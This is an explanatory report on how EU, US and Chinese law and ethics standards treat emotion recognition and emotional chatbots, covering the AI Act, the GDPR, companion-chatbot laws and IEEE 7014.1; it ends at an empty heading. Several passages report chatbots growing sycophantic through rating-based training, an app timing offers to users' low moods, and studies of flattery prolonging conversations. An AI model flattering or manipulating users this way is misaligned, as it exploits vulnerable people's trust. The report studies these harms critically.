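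In the Act, biometric data means personal data that software extracts from someone's body or behaviour, even if the data could not identify them. Voice, gait and heart rate count, but words do not. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices, the definition covers software that infers emotion from the way someone types, but not software that infers it from written text. If the phone company analyses the pitch of a caller's voice, the Act's rules on emotion recognition apply. If it transcribes the call and searches for angry words, they probably don't, even though this exposes the caller's anger just as much.

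| Rule | Uses it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform | Uses the Act allows, except some by law enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties | Uses the Act allows, with minor exemptions | 2 December 2027 |

### The ban at work and in education

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists emotion recognition in workplaces and education among nine banned practices. The ban covers selling systems for this purpose as well as using them, and it applies even if an employee consents. This protects workers who feel they have to agree, such as a call-centre agent who needs a contract renewed.

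The 2025 guidelines use examples from a call centre to show the limits of the ban. The phone company may not use webcams or voice analysis to track whether its agents are angry. It may analyse whether its customers are angry, for instance to help agents cope with them. It may also use the software to train agents, provided the results never reach human resources or affect assessments or promotions. Since one recording contains both voices, the company must make sure the software scores only the caller's.

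The guidelines count recruitment and probation as part of the workplace, so an employer in the EU can't score applicants' emotions in video interviews. In education, the ban covers software that infers whether pupils are interested or paying attention, as the Class Care System in China did.

The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers treatment with approved medical devices, and the guidelines exclude general monitoring of stress or burnout from it. An employer in the EU therefore couldn't use a service like the one in Microsoft's patent on employee stress. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, not theft or fraud.

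The text of the ban mentions only emotions, whereas the general definition also includes intentions, so software that predicts from workers' voices whether they intend to resign may be legal. The ban also doesn't clearly cover a manager who looks at a mood score that a worker produced at home and offered voluntarily, as worker 10 might in the bonus example.

### High-risk duties and the delay

The Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk, apart from the uses it bans. It doesn't forbid high-risk uses, but the developer and deployer must meet a set of requirements. The European Commission's draft gives examples, including software that judges customers' satisfaction from their voices, cameras that detect when part of a concert crowd is becoming aggressive, and a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood, even if only the wearer sees the results.

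A system stays on the list even if a person checks its scores. The Act exempts systems that do only minor tasks, such as preparing a file for a human decision, unless they profile people. Software that scores a caller's mood almost certainly profiles the caller, because it uses personal data to evaluate them.

The Act classifies a product by the purpose its developer sets for it, which raises a problem with general-purpose models. If a phone company uses a chatbot to judge callers' moods, which the chatbot's developer may never have intended, the Act treats the phone company as the developer of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. Many companies that use general models to read emotions could take on these duties without realising it.

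The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use training and test data that suit the people and setting, keep technical records, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. It must also design the system so that a person can oversee and override it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to someone with the right training, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The deployer must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

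Some deployers must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using a system. They are mainly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers, so an ordinary phone company would probably not have to. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is inviting comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft template for this assessment.

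The value of the accuracy duty will depend on how accuracy is measured. If the technical standards measure it by agreement with human judges, a developer could comply fully without showing that its system detects anyone's feelings.

Those standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on how developers manage quality, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

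The high-risk duties were due to apply to emotion recognition from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the heavier than expected burden on companies mainly to the missing standards and to national governments' delays in setting up the bodies that check compliance. Its stated aim is to make compliance easier without lowering the level of protection. During the sixteen-month delay, however, people have less protection than the original Act would have given them.

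The delay is defensible because a small developer that has to prove its system is accurate needs to know what proof an inspector will accept. But a shorter list of duties, such as publishing any accuracy tests the developer had already done, could have applied on time without standards.

The delay also lets more systems avoid the high-risk duties permanently. Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private company that installs voice analysis in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the developer makes no major changes. Developers update their software often,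 so many systems will lose this exemption, though people will argue about which updates count as significant.

The classification guidelines also still seem to be a draft. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after the original deadline of 2 February. FPF's July timeline lists the guidelines among the documents the Commission has yet to issue, and no final version seems to have appeared by late November. Developers can use the examples to plan, but the examples may change.

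### The duty to tell people

The duty to inform, in Article 50(3) of the Act, took effect on time. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the new transparency rules on 2 August 2026. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. A company that breaks the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). A phone company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for breaking the duty, and up to 7%, or €140 million, for breaking the ban.

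The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how to comply. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but inspectors are likely to follow them.

The duty to inform people falls on the deployer, the organisation that decides whether and how to use the system. If a shop hires an agency for a campaign but has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI, the agency is the deployer and would have to inform shoppers. A company outside the EU also has this duty if it intends the system's output to be used in the EU. Someone who uses an emotion detector for private, non-professional purposes doesn't have to inform anyone.

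The deployer must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children and people who aren't customers. A smart speaker company, for example, would have to consider visitors. The duty also applies when software analyses recordings afterwards, so a bank that scores its calls overnight couldn't use the delay as an excuse.

People must get the information no later than their first exposure. For the call centre, this probably means a message before the software starts analysing the caller's voice.

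Under the guidelines, the deployer can choose the form of the notice, as long as the information is clear, distinct from other material and accessible to people with disabilities. It can be written, spoken or a standard icon, and the best choice depends on the place, the audience and the length of exposure. In one example, a computer game shows players a pop-up before it starts, stating that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. In another, an exhibition that uses visitors' faces to sort them by age has a notice at every possible entrance to the room. A railway station with cameras at its ticket gates would need notices at every gate.

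Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating, but not why they use it. In the ink aisle, a notice that the system is operating would be enough under Article 50(3). The guidelines point out that data protection law requires companies to disclose their purposes, so a shop that handles personal data must also explain why it uses the system, either on the notice or some other way.

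The European Commission states that meeting the duty to inform people doesn't excuse intrusive or discriminatory uses, or uses that the Act bans. A school whose cameras inferred pupils' emotions would be breaking the law even if it put a sign on the classroom door.

The one exception is that deployers don't have to inform people about systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. For the Act's other transparency duties, a law has to authorise secrecy explicitly, but here the rules on police powers only have to permit the secret use. Police therefore have more freedom to hide emotion recognition than to hide a chatbot. The guidelines describe the exception in terms of law enforcement authorities' powers, so a shop that scans faces for likely thieves probably can't rely on it.

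### A sign before a test

From August 2026, the phone company must announce that it analyses emotions. Because of the delay, it has no duty under the AI Act until December 2027 to use a system whose developer has tested its accuracy, or to have anyone oversee the results.

Callers may find that nobody at the company can tell them how often the software is wrong, because the developer doesn't yet have to state its accuracy. But early notices let journalists, unions and researchers find out which companies use these systems and test the software before the law requires developers to do so.

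Deployers of older emotion recognition systems probably have to post a notice already, though some might argue otherwise. Under the clause on older systems, "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems only after a significant change in design, if the systems were placed on the market before the high-risk rules take effect. Read literally, the clause could also cover the duty to inform. But that reading would exempt nearly every emotion recognition system now in use from a duty that has supposedly applied since August 2026. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

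The GDPR fills part of the gap by requiring companies to process personal data fairly and keep it accurate. Lawyers disagree about how far the accuracy rule applies to guesses about someone's state of mind, but a company that records "angry" as a fact in a customer's file has a weak legal position.

### When the GDPR requires consent

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for any use of personal data. Consent is one of six. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests (such as saving a life), a public task, and the company's legitimate interests.

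A company that would rather not ask for consent usually claims legitimate interests. It then has to show that its interest is genuine, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the person's rights don't outweigh it. The company may not need emotion analysis, because it can often ask customers how satisfied they are. People's rights may also outweigh its interest, because few people expect a company to score their voices. The Hungarian regulator rejected Budapest Bank's reliance on legitimate interests. Even when a company can rely on them, people can object, and if the purpose is direct marketing, the company must stop.

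The GDPR bars companies from processing special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, political opinions and biometric data used to identify someone, unless an exception applies. For most commercial uses, the only realistic exception is explicit consent. Emotions are not a special category, but data about them can reveal information that belongs to one. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that data counts as sensitive if someone can deduce sensitive facts from it. A year of low mood scores might reveal something about a person's health, though a record of irritation on one call probably would not.

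Here is how the rules would apply to different uses of the phone company's software:

| Use | Does the company need consent? |
|---|---|
| Sends angry callers to a more patient agent | Perhaps not, if it passes the legitimate interests test, informs callers and lets them object |
| Flags callers who may be depressed | Yes, explicit consent in most cases, because this is health data |
| Identifies callers by voice and adds their mood to their files | Yes, explicit consent for the identification in most cases |
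| Automatically refuses a contract because of an anger score | Yes, explicit consent, unless the decision is necessary for the contract or a law allows it |
| Scores the company's own agents | Consent doesn't help, because the AI Act bans it |

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires a company to get consent before reading information from someone's phone or watch, unless it strictly needs the information to provide a service that person asked for. Under this directive, a mood-tracking app that needs a heart rate to work can read it without consent, but an advertiser has to ask.

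The GDPR also sets conditions for valid consent. The company must be able to prove that the person agreed, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Callers who can agree by pressing 1, for example, should not have to write a letter to withdraw. Regulators are suspicious of consent when one side has much more power, or when a company requires people to agree to something its service doesn't need before they can use it. For online services aimed directly at children, a parent must agree for anyone under 16, though countries may lower the age to 13.

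### Data that identifies nobody

A company can avoid the strictest of these rules by not identifying anyone. The GDPR treats biometric data as a special category only when someone uses it to identify a person uniquely. EU privacy regulators' 2019 guidelines on video devices give the example of a shop that estimates customers' age and gender to choose adverts. The special-category rules don't apply if the system doesn't create a template that could single people out. The same reasoning applies to a camera that sorts shoppers into frustrated and calm, unless the scores reveal information in another special category, such as an illness.

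The GDPR's ordinary rules can still apply to a camera that deletes each image within a second. European regulators have generally treated even brief handling of a picture of someone's face as using personal data. The shop then needs a legal basis and has to explain its purpose, but it can try to rely on legitimate interests instead of asking for consent. Only information that is anonymous from the start falls outside the GDPR.

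The AI Act covers more in this respect. In its draft, the European Commission notes of call centres that it doesn't matter whether the system is intended to identify the customer. So the advertiser in the railway station who records only how commuters react as a group would have to tell them about it. This is more than most of the advertisers and retailers McStay interviewed thought necessary, but the Act gives commuters no right to refuse.

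The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Its preamble describes the required consent as freely given, specific, informed and explicit. EU lawmakers did not make consent decisive in the same way for AI that judges people's feelings.

### Illinois and China

Some laws elsewhere rely much more on consent. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to get a written release before it collects a person's voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry, and to tell them in writing why it is collecting the data and how long it will keep it. People can sue the company themselves, for $1,000 if it was negligent or $5,000 if it broke the law recklessly or on purpose. Texas and Washington have similar laws, but leave enforcement of their main biometric statutes to the state attorney general.

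The Illinois law doesn't solve the problem of pressure at work, because it allows employers to require a signed release as a condition of employment. This is close to the opposite of the EU's approach. The law may also not cover systems that identify nobody. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled for Meta over numerical "face signatures" because the signatures could not identify the people in the photographs.

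A second Illinois law, in force since 2020, covers AI analysis of video interviews, whether or not the analysis identifies the applicant. Employers must tell applicants that AI may analyse the video, explain how it works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. These disclosures go further than Article 50(3) requires. But employers don't have to offer another kind of interview to applicants who refuse. The law also covers software that employers in the EU could not use on applicants at all.

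China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is stricter than either in one respect. Organisations may install cameras in public places only when public security requires it, must put up prominent signs, and may not use the images for any other purpose without each person's separate consent. As written, the law would not let a Chinese shop use its security cameras to study shoppers' moods just by adding a line to the sign, while a shop in the EU might be able to.

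The law does not ban reading emotions at work or in schools, where the EU is strictest. It lets employers process staff data without consent when they need it to manage staff under lawful workplace rules or a collective contract. State bodies don't have to inform people if doing so would stop the bodies from carrying out their duties. The public security purpose is also broad enough to cover much of the emotional surveillance that worries ARTICLE 19.

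### Which guideline demands are now law

The EU has turned a good part of the voluntary guidelines into law, though often in a weaker form.

| What guidelines ask for | EU law |
|---|---|
| Tell people that a system is operating | Law since August 2026 |
| Fix the purpose in advance, and tell people what it is | Law since 2018 under the GDPR, for personal data |
| Get consent for any collection of emotional data (Ong) | Law only for some kinds of data and decisions |
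| Let people withdraw and have their data deleted | Mostly law since 2018, with exceptions |
| Keep a person involved | Law since 2018 for some fully automated decisions; for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| Test the system on the people it will analyse | Law from December 2027, but many older systems are exempt |
| Tell people how uncertain the results are | Not law |
| Do not use emotional AI to assess people (McStay and Pavliscak) | Law at work and in education |
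| Show that benefits substantially outweigh harms (the Hume Initiative) | Not law |
| Do not treat emotions as a means to someone else's end (the Hume Initiative) | Not law, though the AI Act bans some manipulation |

All five sets of guidelines that Katirai compared require a defined scope for use, which is also among the oldest requirements in law. The GDPR generally prevents companies from reusing personal data for an incompatible purpose. This rule would probably stop the mission creep in Ong's example of the bank.

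Less of the Hume Initiative's principle of emotional primacy has become law. The AI Act bans systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm, and systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances. The shopping app that learned to send offers when customers were feeling low might not fall under either ban. Low mood is not a listed weakness, and one regretted purchase is rarely a significant harm, although many over several months might be. The Act also has no direct equivalent to McStay and Pavliscak's plan for what to do when software detects a mental health problem.

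Landowska wanted people to know how uncertain the readings were, and this is the clearest case of a demand changing on its way into law. From December 2027, the developer of the phone company's software will have to state its accuracy to the phone company, but not to callers. Under the GDPR, callers can already request a copy of their personal data, including a stored anger score, and have an inaccurate score corrected. Neither law requires the company to tell callers how many of its anger flags are wrong.

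## Do the guidelines cover chatbots that infer feelings from conversation?

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT responds to its users' anger without scoring it, and many people tell it things they would hesitate to tell a friend. The older guidelines fit these systems poorly. The Hume Initiative's, for example, apply to technology explicitly designed to respond to cues of emotion, so a developer can argue that they don't cover a chatbot designed to answer questions. Since 2025, an IEEE working group and several governments have written rules with chatbots in mind.

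### How a chatbot responds to a feeling nobody labelled

Suppose a user types, "Third interview, third rejection. I don't know why I bother." The message doesn't name an emotion, so software that searches for words like "sad" would find nothing. A large language model chooses each word fragment based on the whole conversation, and it learned from text in which people often answered messages like this one with sympathy. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, and raters tend to prefer a kind reply to a list of interview tips. So the model will probably begin its reply with something like "I'm sorry".

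A chatbot does not need to label a message "discouraged" to respond to its mood, because the calculation that selects its words already takes that mood into account. But the same model will name an emotion if asked which one the message expresses. Some voice chatbots turn speech into text first, which loses the tone of voice, while others process the sound directly, so a shaky voice can change the reply even if the words are neutral.

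The company can also use the inferred feeling after the chatbot replies. If the chatbot has a memory, the app may save a note such as "discouraged about job search" and add it to the text the model receives next time. A user who then asks for help with a CV might get a pep talk. The company can also run other software over stored conversations, for example to find users who sound lonely, or train the model on replies that users rated highly or that kept them talking. The model may then become more flattering without anyone planning it, much as the shopping app learned to send offers at low moments.

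JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, links emotional harm to several design features, including sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), humanlike design, and techniques that prolong conversations. It acknowledges that there is little evidence so far that these features cause harm across the population.

### Empathy that nobody designed

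McStay and Vian Bakir, also of Bangor University, call this kind of response "unintentional" empathy. In *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025), they distinguish systems built to empathise from those whose apparent empathy is incidental to how they work. They argue that the law mostly addresses an older technology. The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition reflects criticism of software that sorts faces into a few emotions, which critics compare to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from appearance. A chatbot that never labels a person's emotions avoids that criticism but raises subtler questions about how it adapts to the person over time.

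Text chatbots fall outside the Act's definition because typed words are not biometric data. A voice chatbot does process biometric data, but its developer can argue that it also falls outside the definition because reading emotions isn't its purpose. The Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The GDPR also applies, since a conversation is personal data, and one about depression is health data. Neither law specifically requires companies to tell chatbot users that the system responds to their feelings.

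McStay and Bakir want soft law to fill the gap, with detailed recommendations for developers and research ethics committees. McStay has a stake in such standards, but that doesn't weaken the case that the gap exists, because the gap follows from the wording of the Act.

Users can see part of a chatbot's inference in its reply, which is one advantage over the call centre's software. If the chatbot offers condolences to someone who is only tired, that person can correct it in the next message, but users can't correct a saved note or a later analysis that they don't know about.

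### What "you are talking to an AI" leaves out

Someone who tells a chatbot about a rejection presumably wants a reply that takes it into account. Asking permission before each sympathetic sentence would be absurd. A refusal would also be hard to honour, because a model can't process the words without also processing the mood they convey. Consent is more useful for other things a company can do with the conversation, because the company can offer each as a separate choice.

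| What the company does with the feeling | Would a user expect it? | What choice could the company offer? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts the reply | Usually | A plainer style of reply |
| Saves it for later conversations | Sometimes | Memory that is off until the user turns it on, with notes they can read and delete |
| Trains future models on it | Less often | Separate permission |
| Uses it to keep the user talking or to sell things | Rarely | Separate permission, or a promise not to do it |

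The notice that a user is talking to a machine covers none of these rows. It gives at most part of the first of the seven facts that a full notice about emotional AI would contain, because the user learns that a system is operating but not that it infers feelings. A better notice might read: "This chatbot adapts to how you seem to feel, but it has no feelings of its own. It saves notes about your mood only if you turn on memory. We don't use them to choose adverts."

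The virtual reality experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that a chatbot may influence people just as much when they know what it is reading, so users may need limits on how companies design chatbots as well as better notices.

### What people tell chatbots

From 7 to 17 November 2025, the Emotional AI Lab had the polling firm Walnut Unlimited survey 1,009 UK teenagers aged 13 to 18 who use AI companions (*UK national survey on teen AI companion user attitudes*, 2026). The firm screened 1,279 teenagers to find them, so about 79% of those screened were users. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports that 78% of the users named ChatGPT, and that the most common reason for using a companion was to get advice. Romance and sex came last, at around 5%. The 79% therefore reflects a broad idea of what a companion is, and probably includes many teenagers who would just say they use ChatGPT.

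Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) gives the main results:

- 52% had confided in an AI companion about something important or serious at least once, while 44% said they would never choose one over a real person for a serious matter.
- 56% believed that these systems can think or understand, but 77% said it was false that they can feel.
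- 53% had moderate to complete trust in the information and advice they received, and 13% had moderate or complete distrust.
- 32% found the conversations more satisfying than those with friends, and 44% found them less satisfying.
- 67% said AI companions did not affect their friendships, 26% said they helped them make more friends, and 7% said they replaced some friendships.

The survey gives little sign of harm to most of these teenagers. But 7% is about 70 of the people surveyed, and one survey can't establish whether AI displaced their friends or whether they turned to it because they were already lonely. Most users already know that the system doesn't feel, so a notice reminding them that it isn't human adds little. The survey doesn't show how many know that the company may keep what they confide.

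Trust in AI companions looks lower in another British study, Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), in which one in four young people trusted their companion "completely" or "quite a bit". The Lab's 53% also counts moderate trust, which may explain much of the difference. In Autonomy's study, two in five had used a companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support, and half were comfortable discussing their mental health with a "confidential" one. The word "confidential" may have affected their answers, and a notice that says only "this is an AI" doesn't tell users whether a companion is confidential.

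Adults use chatbots in this way too. JCOTS cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 14% of American adults used them for companionship or emotional support. It also cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which about a third of respondents had used them for emotional support in the previous year.

### How researchers study private conversations

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. People's conversations are better evidence, but reading them intrudes on their privacy.

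According to The Daily Perspective's *Flattery and Romance* (2026), Stanford researchers analysed 391,000 messages from 19 people who had been harmed by chatbots. They found sycophancy in over 80% of the chatbots' responses. When users expressed romantic interest, chatbots responded in kind 7.4 times more often, and conversations lasted twice as long. Because all 19 people had been harmed, the results don't show how often ordinary users have such conversations. They also don't prove that the chatbots' romantic replies kept people talking, since people who fall for a chatbot may talk longer anyway.

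For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, so that they did not have to read them. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a 28-day randomised trial, approved by an ethics board, with nearly 1,000 volunteers. Very heavy use was associated with more self-reported signs of dependence, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

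The volunteers in the trial had agreed to take part in research, but consent is a harder question for the automated search. Keeping human readers out protects privacy. It doesn't show that users agreed to have their feelings measured, and asking the users behind 3 million conversations is much harder than asking 19 people. The search also shows that a company can turn ordinary conversations into emotional data long after they end. It could use the same method to find the users who are easiest to keep online.

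### IEEE 7014.1

IEEE 7014.1, which extends IEEE's 2024 standard, covers general-purpose AI that companies market as partners, companions, personal AI, co-pilots, agents or assistants. This includes most of the chatbots that people confide in, because their makers call them assistants. But a company might argue that a chatbot it sells as a reference tool falls outside the scope, even if lonely people regularly talk to it.

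IEEE authorised the project in March 2024, and its standards board approved the text in February 2026 (IEEE, 2026). About 70 people from many countries and disciplines worked on it. Two workshops in Tokyo in June 2024 contributed Japanese views, which IEEE's *Ethics and Empathy-Based Human-AI Partnering* summarises. But in 2024 McStay told an IEEE newsletter that time zones were making the process less fair, because only very committed volunteers would join calls in the middle of the night.

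The standard distinguishes weak from strong empathy. Weak empathy means detecting and responding to a person's emotional state without feeling anything. Strong empathy, the human kind, adds shared feeling and a sense of responsibility for the other person. McStay thinks that today's systems have only weak empathy but that developers make them appear to have strong empathy. The standard treats confusion between the two as a central harm.

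It makes 29 recommendations. Those that matter most for consent and transparency, as McStay and the Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* describe them, cover four areas:

- Disclosure: the company should explain weak empathy when someone first uses the system, repeat the explanation during long sessions, and mark replies that simulate emotional support.
- Dependency: developers should design for well-being and not for time spent in the app, avoid flattery that keeps people engaged, look for early signs of dependency, and direct distressed users towards human help.
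- Intimate data: the system should respect privacy, including people's emotional and biometric signals.
- Consent: the standard addresses it in sections on intimate and sexual interaction and on "ghostbots", which imitate people who have died.

The repeated disclosure improves on the older guidelines, because someone who reads an explanation on the first day may not have it in mind six months later, when the chatbot writes that it will always be there. Li and Shih note that help from AI calms people less when they know where it comes from. Marking supportive replies is still better than offering comfort that depends on a misunderstanding.

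An explanation of weak empathy helps people understand what the chatbot is, but not what the company does with their words. The Hume Initiative's "ongoing informed consent" would cover both. The IEEE approach relies more on good design. This suits a chatbot that can't hold a conversation without responding to feelings, but users have to trust the company about how it remembers, trains on and analyzes what they say.

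An auditor could open an app and check whether the explanation appears, but would need access to the company's records to check whether it trained its model to prolong emotional conversations. McStay accepts that a standard "counts for little" until regulators refer to it in codes of practice, procurement rules or official guidance.

### Companion laws in California, New York and China

Lawmakers have moved faster on chatbots than they did on cameras that read faces. JCOTS counts 16 American states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, with some of the most detailed laws in California and New York. China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

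| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Systems designed to simulate a relationship, with memory and unprompted questions about emotions | Humanlike services that provide ongoing emotional interaction |
| What users are told | That it is AI, if they might think otherwise; known minors always, with a reminder every three hours | That they are not communicating with a human, at the start and every three hours | That they are interacting with AI, with extra reminders for users who show signs of dependence |
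| Dependency | Risk assessments and audits for child safety | From January 2027, no features that build emotional dependency in under-18s | No inducing dependency at any age |
| What people confide | No limit on storage or reuse in the companion law | From January 2027, no use of minors' personal information to foster engagement | Separate consent to train models on sensitive data; a right to delete conversations |
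| Suicidal thoughts | Refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |

The California column mainly follows the text of *California SB 243* (2025), and the China column follows Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

Neither American notice mentions feelings. This is surprising in New York, because the state's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines "emotional recognition algorithms" to include software that interprets emotional signals in text. The AI Act's definition leaves out text. An earlier bill on the New York State Senate website would have required companions to state that they are "unable to feel human emotion". McStay writes that New York already requires this reminder, but the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), the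 version that became law, requires the notice to state only that the user isn't communicating with a human.

California also dropped a stronger provision from its companion chatbot law before passing it. The draft described in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent emotionally manipulative ways of keeping users engaged. In September 2026 the state added a law that requires chatbot developers to publish annual assessments of the risks to children and to accept independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

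New York's newer law, signed on 28 October 2026, bans companion chatbots from offering a dozen "unsafe" features to anyone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* lists simulated emotional relationships among them. The law firm Fox Rothschild contrasts the ban with state privacy laws that restrict what companies do with minors' data or require consent for it. Under the ban, children don't have to judge a risk they can't see, but companies have to find out who is a child. They must offer a way to check age that doesn't need government identification, and delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

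Only China makes users' consent central to what happens to their conversations. Companies there need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from chats, and they generally need explicit consent to share the chats with others. But fines under these rules can't exceed 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which a large company could easily absorb.

All three approaches share a weakness in how they define companion chatbots. New York's 2025 law covers only systems that have all three of its listed features, so a chatbot that remembers its users but never asks about their feelings unprompted may fall outside it. China excludes work assistants and services that answer factual questions, although people may use the same general chatbot for help with a spreadsheet and a break-up. JCOTS concludes that the distinction between companions and chatbots that people happen to use for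 companionship isn't meaningful for policy. The Lab's survey supports this, since ChatGPT was by far the most common companion.

The British government plans to ban romantic companion chatbots for under-18s and to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" in other chatbots. The restriction could apply to general chatbots, but nobody has yet defined the phrase. McStay argues that a rule limited to sexual role-play would not cover a chatbot that a teenager treats as a confidant.

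### When the law requires a chatbot to look for distress

To refer suicidal users to a crisis line, a company has to check what its users write for signs of suicidal thoughts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025) requires AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts, and California requires "evidence-based methods" of measuring them. According to the law firm ZwillGen, this wording suggests that a simple keyword filter won't be enough. Such a filter would miss "everyone would be better off without me" and flag "this homework is killing me". Software that does better has to analyze more of the conversation, which makes it more intrusive.

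How much harm detection does depends heavily on what happens after a flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 100,000 users, of whom 100 are in danger. Its software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is 999 people:

90 ÷ (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

If each flag leads to a message with a helpline number, 999 people see one they didn't need, and 90 see one that might save their lives. Most people would accept that. If each flag leads to a phone call to a parent or emergency contact, as China's rules could require, the service might alarm 999 families and reveal that their relatives had been confiding in a chatbot. A human review before each call would reduce mistakes, but a stranger would then read the conversations.

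A call made to protect a teenager may itself cause harm. Users told the Lab that they valued being able to speak without criticism or social repercussions. A boy who tells a chatbot that he is gay and in despair may have chosen it because his parents don't know. But a parent whose child died after a chatbot offered only a phone number would have good reason to ask why nobody called. Breaking a confidence is justified only when the danger to life is serious and fairly certain, which is roughly the rule therapists follow.

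A service can detect signs of a crisis without creating a lasting record. It can check each message as it arrives, show the helpline number and keep only a count. This would be compatible with California's companion chatbot law, which requires annual reports from July 2027 that give the number of referrals without any information that identifies users. But the law doesn't require companies to delete individual flags or stop them from using the flags for something else. A clause limiting the flags to crisis response would protect users without weakening detection.

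Dependency is harder to detect without a record because it develops over weeks. Software that looks for early signs, as IEEE recommends, may need to keep a history of each person's moods, which the company could also use to keep its most attached users. The three-hour reminders in California and New York avoid this problem because a timer doesn't require data about feelings. But they will also interrupt people who are writing a novel, and miss someone who talks to a chatbot for twenty minutes every night instead of calling a friend.

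Companies should tell users about detection before users confide anything. California makes operators publish their suicide protocols on their websites, where few teenagers will look. One sentence at the start of a chat could explain what the chatbot does if someone mentions suicide and whether it contacts anyone. Some users would then say less, especially if the response is a call to their parents rather than a helpline number.

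## How do these guidelines differ from general AI ethics frameworks?

Guidelines for emotional AI apply to a chatbot only if its developer accepts that it counts as emotional AI. General AI ethics frameworks cover all AI, so they avoid this problem. Governments and professional bodies wrote many of these frameworks in the same years as the early emotional AI guidelines, and the two share much of their vocabulary. They differ most on consent and on whether a system must work before anyone may use it.

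### The main frameworks

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a group of 52 experts, set seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. In 2020 the group published a checklist that companies can use to assess themselves. An earlier version included a question about whether a system makes clear that it only simulates social interaction and cannot feel. IEEE recommended something similar for AI companions years later.

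The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 as the first AI standard agreed between governments. Digital Policy Alert lists five principles: inclusive growth and well-being, respect for human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. The 2024 revision puts more weight on safety, privacy and accurate information, and 47 jurisdictions endorse it, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

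UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is addressed mainly to governments. Its many recommendations include making people aware of technologies that recognise and mimic emotions, and examining their ethical implications, especially where children are involved.

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) has a chapter on affective computing, under which a system in an intimate relationship with its user must not manipulate the user psychologically unless the user knows about it and has opted in. The IEEE working group on emulated empathy considered the book one possible foundation for its own standard, alongside the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

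The Council of Europe has moved further towards law than the others. In May 2019 its foreign ministers agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). This led to a treaty that opened for signature in 2024 and binds the countries that ratify it. The Council's data protection committee also published guidelines on facial recognition in 2021. They are mostly about identifying people, but their statement that nobody should link emotion recognition to hiring, insurance or education is the firmest on emotional AI in any of these texts.

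### What 84 documents agree on

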